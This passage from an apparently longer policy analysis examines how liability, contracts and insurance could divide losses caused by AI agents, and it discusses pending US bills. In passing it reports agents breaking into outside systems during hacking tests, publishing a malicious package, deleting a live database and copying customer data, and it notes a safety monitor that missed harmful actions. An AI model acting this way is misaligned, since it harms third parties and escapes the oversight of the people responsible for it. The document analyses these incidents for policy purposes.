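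The other evidence is only suggestive. Hinton cites a count from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that rose from 179 reported AI incidents in 2023 to 453 in 2025. Companies used much more AI in 2025, and journalists paid more attention to it, so the increase does not show that each use had become riskier. The figures also don't measure how much the incidents cost. Allianz estimates that a case like the truck crash, or a large suit over exaggerated AI claims, could cost the industry about $100 million, a fraction of what Merck claimed.

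### How closely agent incidents resemble these events

The clearest similarity between AI agents and the software behind past cascading losses is that many companies depend on a few suppliers. Michael Bruch of Allianz warns that "an issue with one model could become a worldwide issue", and the CrowdStrike outage showed how quickly that can happen with ordinary software. Agents can also spread damage the way NotPetya did, through software that other companies trust. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI reached outside systems this way. It did much less harm than NotPetya, partly because, unlike NotPetya, it was not built to destroy data.

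Unlike the attackers in most of these events, the companies running the agents in the 2026 break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic, could be identified and had money. NotPetya's victims could not collect from Russia's government, and MOVEit's victims could not collect from the criminals who exploited the software. Victims and insurers therefore argued over whether suppliers such as PBI and Blackbaud were liable. After an agent break-in, a victim's insurer would have a much better reason to sue the AI company, and less reason to pursue a supplier whose mistake had only made the break-in easier.

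That advantage disappears if the deployer is a small company that has no assets or that nobody can trace. The victims would then be in much the same position as NotPetya's victims, and the host or the developer might become the defendant worth suing, as PBI was.

Stolen data may also do less harm when the intruder is known. People affected by the MOVEit breach had to worry about what criminals would do with their records. A developer that discovers its agent has copied a customer database can delete the copy and have an outside expert confirm the deletion. The company that lost the data may still have to notify everyone affected, because many notification laws depend on whether someone obtained the data without permission. Its insurer would pay for the letters and lawyers but might face fewer claims over later fraud.

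The CrowdStrike outage is the closest match to a widespread agent failure, because a known company caused it by accident. Nearly all the companies directly affected were CrowdStrike's customers, and their contracts limited what they could claim. If a faulty model update made thousands of agents delete their owners' files, most victims would also be the developer's customers, directly or through a company like Cursor, and the usual liability caps would apply to many of their claims. Those caps would not protect the developer if an agent broke into a company that had no contract with it, but a break-in usually affects far fewer victims.

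## Which division of losses reduces harm, and the proposals built on it

Liability, contracts and insurance determine who pays after an agent causes a loss, and they also affect how much each company spends beforehand to prevent one. Economists judge liability rules mainly by their effect on that spending. Making each company pay in proportion to its fault can leave all of them spending too little on prevention, even though the division looks fair.

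### Why a share of the loss is a weak incentive

Economic models of accidents usually look for the lowest total of precaution costs and expected losses. Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts with Uncertainty*, writes this for two companies, X and Y, in essentially this form:

Total cost = cost of X's care + cost of Y's care + P × A

P and A are the probability and size of the loss. As in Learned Hand's test for negligence, a precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. But a company that bears a share s of the loss saves only s times that amount by taking the precaution.

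Suppose the host in the invented incident could spend $300,000 on a system that detects and stops attacking agents, cutting the chance of the $20 million loss from 10% to 8%. The expected loss would fall by $400,000, a net gain to society of $100,000. But the host bears only 10% of the loss, so it would save only $40,000 and would not install the system. It would have to bear at least 75% of the loss to recover the system's cost.

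If the host bore a larger share of the loss, someone else would bear a smaller one and have less incentive to prevent it. Holmstrom (1981), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied the same problem among people who work together. His theorem, as Rasmusen (1987) restates it, is that no contract that divides all of a team's output among its members can get them to choose the efficient level of effort. Shares of a loss also add up to 100%, so no division can make every company take the whole loss into account.

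Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, consider two firms that dump waste at one landfill and pay for the clean-up in proportion to what they dumped. They find that both firms dump too much, because when one dumps more, part of the extra cost falls on the other. This happens under strict liability even when both can pay in full.

Justia's *Injury and Accident Law* notes that strict liability could work if each party faced the full damages instead of a share of them. The developer, deployer and host would then together pay $60 million for a $20 million loss. If the victim kept the extra $40 million, it might profit from an attack, so that money would have to go to the state or a fund. The three companies would also have a strong reason to hide the accident.

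How the companies' precautions affect each other also matters. Guttel finds in *Shared Liability* that companies tend to rely on one another when one company's precaution makes the others' less useful. For example, a host that blocks all outgoing traffic makes the deployer's own barrier less important, so each may wait for the other to act. When precautions reinforce each other, such as an alert and an off switch, liability can instead lead companies to spend too much on them.

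### How negligence can repair the incentive

A negligence rule avoids fixed shares. A company that took reasonable care owes nothing, and if only one company was careless, it owes all the damages. Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, argued that negligence therefore gives each company the right incentive, regardless of how a court would divide the damages among several careless companies.

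Suppose a court would treat the host's $300,000 system as part of reasonable care. If the other companies are careful and the host doesn't buy the system, the host has a 10% chance of owing $20 million, an expected cost of $2 million, so buying it is much cheaper. Kornhauser and Revesz get the same result if a careless company owes only the extra loss it caused, because that loss is $400,000 here, still more than the system costs.

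Dividing damages between two careless companies can still lead both to take care. Suppose the deployer could also spend $300,000 on a safeguard that cuts the risk by two percentage points. Neither company has bought its safeguard, and a court would put 90% of the damages on the deployer. The host expects to pay $200,000, so it has no reason to change. But the deployer expects to pay $1.8 million, so it buys its safeguard. The host is then the only careless company and has an 8% chance of owing the full $20 million, so it buys its safeguard too.

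This argument depends on the court knowing what reasonable care is. If a court decided that hosts had no duty to look for attacking agents, the host would owe nothing and would again have no reason to buy the system. Golding also shows that the division of damages matters when companies know more than the court. A rule that makes careless companies contribute can then work better than one that makes whichever company the victim sues pay everything. Developers and deployers hold the logs, so they will usually know more than the court.

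Yao offers courts a "Reasonable Agent" standard, under which a developer would have to build agents that check their plans against the user's limits, disclose uncertainty, confirm important steps and keep detailed logs. A confirmation step would probably have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, but the standard would help less with a hacking test that no longer has any connection to a user's wishes.

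Another weakness of negligence is that even when everyone takes reasonable care, the victim bears the remaining loss, which is $1.6 million a year if the 8% is an annual risk. The companies don't count that loss when they decide how many agents to run.

### The cheapest avoider

Guido Calabresi, a legal scholar who helped found the economic study of accidents, proposed placing a loss on the party that could avoid it most cheaply. His rule suits cases like PocketOS's, where Railway had already built a delay into its dashboard and only had to extend it to another channel.

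Often no single company is the cheapest avoider of losses caused by an AI agent. The developer can train a model to stop when it reaches a stranger's system, the deployer can limit its permissions, and the host can shut down its server. Each precaution may be worth its cost even after the other companies have taken theirs. If one company had to pay for the whole loss, the others would have no reason to take their precautions unless a contract required them to.

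The principle works better when applied to one step of an incident at a time, such as the damage that occurs after the host receives a precise warning.

### Companies too poor to pay

All of these incentives weaken when a company cannot pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, explains that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. They take too little care and engage in too much risky activity, because others bear part of the cost.

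The deployer in the invented incident has $3 million. Suppose it alone would be liable for the $20 million loss, and could cut the risk of that loss from 10% to 8% by spending $250,000. Under strict liability, the deployer can lose only the $3 million it has, so the precaution saves it an expected 2% of $3 million, or $60,000. It therefore would not spend the money.

Negligence works better here. Buying the precaution would free the deployer from all liability, saving it 10% of $3 million, or $300,000, so it would buy it. If the deployer had only $2 million, it would not buy the precaution under either rule. Shavell similarly finds that, in general, a shortage of money is less of a problem under negligence, but a company with little enough money still takes too little care.

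Poor companies also have less reason to insure. If the deployer bought $20 million of cover, 85% of its premium would pay for losses it could not have paid itself. Insurance would protect the victim, but the deployer may reasonably see it as a bad purchase.

Joint and several liability can reduce harm by making a richer company liable for the deployer's share, but Kornhauser and Revesz find that it does not always do so. A host with modest assets might be able to pay its own share and take care to avoid having to. If it also had to cover an insolvent deployer's share, an accident might bankrupt it whatever it did, so it could start taking as little care as the deployer, which they call a "domino" effect.

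### What bargaining can fix

Companies that have contracts with each other can correct some bad incentives themselves. The host won't spend $300,000 on a system that saves it $40,000, but the developer and the deployer would also benefit from the system and could help pay for it through higher fees.

Whether they would depends on how the law divides the loss. The table shows how much of the $400,000 saving each company receives, using the court's shares of fault:

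| Rule | Developer | Deployer | Host | These three together | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability, deployer can pay everything | $120,000 | $160,000 | $40,000 | $320,000 | $80,000 |
| Several liability, deployer has $3 million | $120,000 | $60,000 | $40,000 | $220,000 | $180,000 |
| Joint and several liability, deployer has $3 million | $195,000 | $60,000 | $65,000 | $320,000 | $80,000 |
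| Reallocation by fault, deployer has $3 million | $170,000 | $60,000 | $56,667 | $286,667 | $113,333 |

If the deployer can pay everything, the system saves the three companies $320,000 between them, so they can agree to buy it for $300,000. If the deployer has only $3 million and liability is several, the system saves them $220,000, which is too little to justify buying it. Joint and several liability makes the purchase worthwhile again, because the developer and host would have to cover whatever part of its share the deployer couldn't pay. Under reallocation, the savings are slightly less than the system's price.

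The victim would be willing to contribute too, but nobody knows before the accident which company an agent will attack. If the system cost $350,000, society would still benefit from buying it, but the three companies would reject it under every rule in the table. Only a rule imposed from outside can fix this, because even with better contracts between them, none of the three has a reason to count an outside company's savings.

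Even when companies could strike a bargain, they may not. A start-up cannot renegotiate a cloud provider's standard terms, and a host would need to spread the cost of a detection system over thousands of customers with very different risks.

A good reform should therefore make the companies that can prevent a loss take all of it into account, including the part that falls on strangers. It should also work when one of those companies has little money.

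### Strict liability for developers

Law professor Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues for strict liability because courts would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Weil adds that negligence only requires developers to follow well-established safety practices. Under strict liability, a developer pays for every accident, so it also has a reason to look for new safety practices. This matters because nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe.

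The best objection to making the developer always pay is that deployers can prevent accidents too. Under that rule, a deployer could give its agent unlimited permissions without paying for the losses that result. A developer that runs the model on its own servers could charge careless customers more or refuse to serve them, but the developer of an open-weight model may never learn who is using it.

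Critics also worry that strict liability would discourage innovation. Weil answers that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that governments can subsidise useful research directly. His answer assumes that developers capture most of the benefits or that the subsidies reach the right projects, and neither is certain. But letting developers pass their accident costs to strangers is also a subsidy, and it is badly targeted.

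Liability also has limits that no change in the standard of fault would remove. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, notes that developers may move to countries with weaker rules, and that the prospect of paying damages has little influence on governments. The second limit would apply to government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

Strict liability seems most justified where one company trains the model, runs the agent and controls the test, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. It is then less likely to weaken someone else's incentive to prevent harm, and the company can usually pay for the losses from an ordinary break-in.

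### Bills in Congress

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks support the White House's preference for existing liability law, according to Eastland. Several members of Congress want to change that law.

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced the proposal that most closely addresses the 2026 break-ins. It would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The senators argue that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent such attacks (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

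In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That would help people who are left out of bargaining. On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

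The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in 2025, would treat AI more like a product. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* lists claims for defective design, failure to warn and breach of an express warranty. Deployers would be liable if they substantially altered or misused a system, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

The act would apply to any suit filed after it becomes law, even if the harm happened earlier (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*). That could help victims of past accidents, but it cannot change how careful anyone was before the law passed. Foreign developers would have to name a representative in the United States to receive lawsuits, so victims would know where to send their claims, though they might still find no assets to collect from.

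Two other drafts rely on a duty of care, which is closer to negligence. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes the Trump America AI Act, which would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

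| Proposal | Main change to liability | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill | Operators and developers liable for agents' hacking | Introduced |
| AI LEAD Act | Product liability for developers and some deployers | Introduced |
| CLAIM Act | Easier for third parties to sue developers | Draft |
| Trump America AI Act | Duty of care for developers and deployers | Discussion draft |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Duty of care for AI companies | Draft |

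None of these appears to have become law by early December. The negotiators' draft would override state AI laws and could affect California's AB 316, depending on the draft's final wording. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws for the most powerful models, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that these focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Such laws do not compensate victims, but the incident reports could help a victim prove that an accident was foreseeable.

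### Punitive damages for near misses

Even a very large developer could not pay for the losses from a catastrophe. Weil proposes charging developers for the risk of catastrophe after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse.

Weil imagines an AI system that deceives people into joining a dangerous drug trial. It harms 100 people, who each lose $100,000, so ordinary damages are $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

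American courts would be unlikely to award the punitive damages Weil proposes today. They normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards above nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. Weil's award is 200 times the ordinary damages. Weil thinks that state courts or legislatures could relax the recklessness requirement, but a legislature cannot remove the constitutional limit.

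The probability is also very hard to estimate. If the jury found a risk of 0.02% instead of 0.2%, the award would fall from $2 billion to $200 million, and no expert could reliably tell those two risks apart. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar guesses earlier, while a jury at least knows how the system failed. This is a fair point about regulation in general, but a regulator can require a barrier around a dangerous test without estimating the dollar cost of the catastrophe it might prevent.

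In the example, the developer also pays too little unless a near miss is almost certain. If only one in ten such systems caused a small accident first, the developer's expected bill would be $200 million for a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be ten times larger to correct this. Weil accepts that the approach works badly for risks that give no warning.

A more practical worry is that developers would focus on preventing or hiding small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes the problem and proposes that awards depend heavily on how closely the small harm is correlated with the large risk, so that a developer that reduced one would also have to reduce the other. Hidden accidents need a different remedy, such as a duty to report. In October, the White House's AI task force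 warned developers to disclose incidents immediately, but Eastland reports that it did not specify the consequences.

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. This is a version of Holmstrom's solution, because the companies pay more than the victims lose. None of the five bills and drafts, as described here, includes the proposal, but Weil is still promoting it. Harvard (2026) announced a February talk on combining it with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

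### Compulsory insurance

An insurance requirement more directly addresses the problem of companies too poor to pay for the harm they cause. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, that person's expected liability is only $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, so the person has to take much more of the harm into account when deciding whether to go ahead.

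How insurance affects care depends on whether the insurer can tell when the risk falls. Without insurance, cutting the risk of an accident by a tenth of a percentage point saves this person $100. An insurer that notices the same cut lowers the premium by $500. If the insurer can't detect it, the premium stays the same and somebody else pays for the accident, so insurance can make the person less careful. Paying the premium also leaves the person with less to lose.

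For that reason, Shavell finds that a minimum asset requirement can work better when insurers cannot observe how careful a company is. Companies below the minimum could not run risky agents, and those above it would still have their own money at stake. But the requirement also excludes small companies whose agents would do more good than harm. Insurance can exclude them too. The deployer in the invented incident has only $3 million, and insuring a 10% annual risk of a $20 million loss would cost it about $2 million a year.

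Weil would require more insurance cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. But many insurers are excluding AI, so the law might require a policy that nobody sells. Weil accepts that a developer that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough capital to cover itself could not deploy its system. This result is sensible for an exceptionally dangerous model, but it would also bar a small company from deploying a bookkeeping agent just because insurers lack data.

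When a requirement takes effect also matters, because one that began at product launch would not have covered the unreleased model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The proposal in Weil's longer paper would cover training as well as deployment.

Compulsory insurance might not cover punitive damages either. California does not let insurers pay them, so an insurer there would have little reason to charge for the catastrophic risks that Weil's proposed awards are meant to account for.

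### Pricing cover from an agent's behaviour

Insurance would be more likely to encourage care if insurers could see how an agent behaves. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing premiums on the record of an agent's actions, as well as on the customer's assets and the task.

Their method scores each action on how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it comes in the task and how clearly an insurer could attribute a loss to it. The score for how hard the action is to undo multiplies the others, so an action that only reads a file, which leaves nothing to undo, adds nothing to the risk. The method then estimates the probability and size of a claim and applies the policy's deductible and limit. The premium covers the expected claim plus an extra charge for the worst cases.

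In a simulated portfolio, the average pricing error fell from about $17,700 to $569. Under one flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial users received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the method's own rules defined the losses it had to predict. Experts accepted 295 of the 300 loss labels they reviewed, which shows that the rules are reasonable but not that they match real claims.

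The method did much worse on real behaviour. In 5,000 recorded runs of coding agents, its risk score ranked a bad run as riskier than a good one 63.7% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A more complex model reached 67.6%, but its scores would be harder to explain to a customer.

Xu and colleagues point out that an accurate insurance premium only transfers a loss, while stopping an agent before an irreversible action can prevent it. Their system asks for human review when the expected saving exceeds the cost of the review. On 1,000 real runs, this cut the estimated average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. A rule like this should have flagged the deletion of a live database at PocketOS.

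An insurer might object that the customer controls the records and could alter them, or that the agent could. The insurer can require the customer to store the records where neither can change them. The method also scores actions and does not rely on an AI judge, which helps because Anthropic's own monitor missed most harmful actions when it could read the model's explanations.

The larger limitation is that the approach works only for some agents. Xu and colleagues conclude that an insurer can price coverage for an agent only when the agent has a defined role, limited permissions and a history of similar tasks. An invoicing agent could meet these conditions, but a new research model in a hacking test would not, so the approach is least useful for the agents that caused most of the 2026 break-ins.

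### One company that always pays

Nuclear law deals with shared responsibility by directing claims to the plant's operator. Under international conventions from the early 1960s, the operator is strictly liable for an accident, and victims generally cannot sue the company that designed or supplied the reactor. Lawyers call this *channelling*. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gets a similar result through insurance, since the operator's cover also protects suppliers found liable.

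With channelling, an agent's victim would not have to prove whose mistake let the agent act, which is the hardest part of a lawsuit. Insurers could also put all their capacity behind one company instead of selling the developer, deployer and host separate policies for the same accident.

But unlike a nuclear plant, an agent has several possible operators. If the deployer always paid, many victims would be left with a claim against a start-up that might be unable to pay. If the developer always paid, deployers and hosts would have less reason to be careful. A compromise would let the victim collect everything from the developer, which could then recover money from a careless deployer or host. The victim would get paid quickly, and deployers and hosts would keep some incentive to be careful. Lior's suggestion, reported by Axios, that frontier labs bear primary responsibility could develop into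 a rule like this.

Weil objects to copying the Price-Anderson Act because it also limits total liability, so the public bears the rest of a very large loss. Weil thinks this is tolerable for nuclear power, because regulators know how to make plants safe, but not for very capable AI, which they don't know how to make safe. The objection is convincing, but it applies only to the limit, and a legislature could channel claims to one company without capping what that company owes. The Hawley–Murphy bill would instead make both operators and developers liable.

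### Mutual pools and state backstops

In a *mutual pool*, companies insure one another. Shipowners have done this since the 19th century, and US nuclear operators do it for large accidents. As of 2024, each large American reactor had $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident cost more than that, every operator would contribute, bringing the total available to about $16 billion.

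AI developers that insure one another through a shared pool could be good at monitoring each other's safety. They understand one another's safety practices better than an outside insurer does, and each would have a reason to complain if another member ran dangerous tests. But there are only a few large developers and they compete fiercely, so they might refuse to share the details of an accident or use the pool's entry rules to keep out newcomers. An independent inspector could review confidential records and set each member's fee without showing the records to its rivals.

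A pool still cannot diversify away a failure that hits all its members at once. Xu and colleagues reach the same conclusion mathematically and suggest limits, reinsurance, exclusions or a public backstop for such events.

Under the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, insurers pay the first part of a large terrorism loss and the government pays 80% of the rest, with a $100 billion limit on the whole programme. A similar scheme for AI would make insurers more willing to sell cover and would make victims of a very large accident more likely to receive some compensation.

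Developers might take more risks if taxpayers bore the worst losses. The government could reduce that danger by charging developers in advance according to risk, making them pay losses up to a high threshold, and later recovering from them what it paid above that. These measures would not fully solve the problem, because the government would have to estimate the same catastrophic risks that private insurers find too hard to price. Pools and backstops for AI appear to remain academic proposals.

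### Responsibility tied to certification

Zhang and Xu propose certified access for agents on platforms, which could also affect who pays. To qualify, an agent would have to stay within its user's own permissions, and the user would have to be able to withdraw the agent's authority.

Without certification, an agent's provider has the same weak incentive to improve safety as the host in the $300,000 example. Certification replaces that gradual incentive with a threshold for access. A provider whose agent falls even slightly short of the standard can be shut out and lose the whole business. Negligence also sets a threshold, but the risk of losing access would influence even a start-up that could never pay damages.

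A legislature might go further and give certified companies immunity. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes offering immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and disclosure. Companies would have less reason to hide accidents, but they would also have no financial reason to do more than the auditor required, and the victim would bear the cost of anything the auditor missed.

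It would be better to treat a certificate as evidence of reasonable care, and to keep the provider liable if its agent exceeds its authority. Access to the platforms would still be a good enough reason for the provider to pay for certification, and an insurer could also offer it a lower premium.

Certification would do little about break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, because it controls agents that log in with a user's permission, and OpenAI's agents had no permission to be there. It fits disputes such as Amazon's with Perplexity much better, because the platform can detect the agent, identify the company behind it and block it before it causes a loss.
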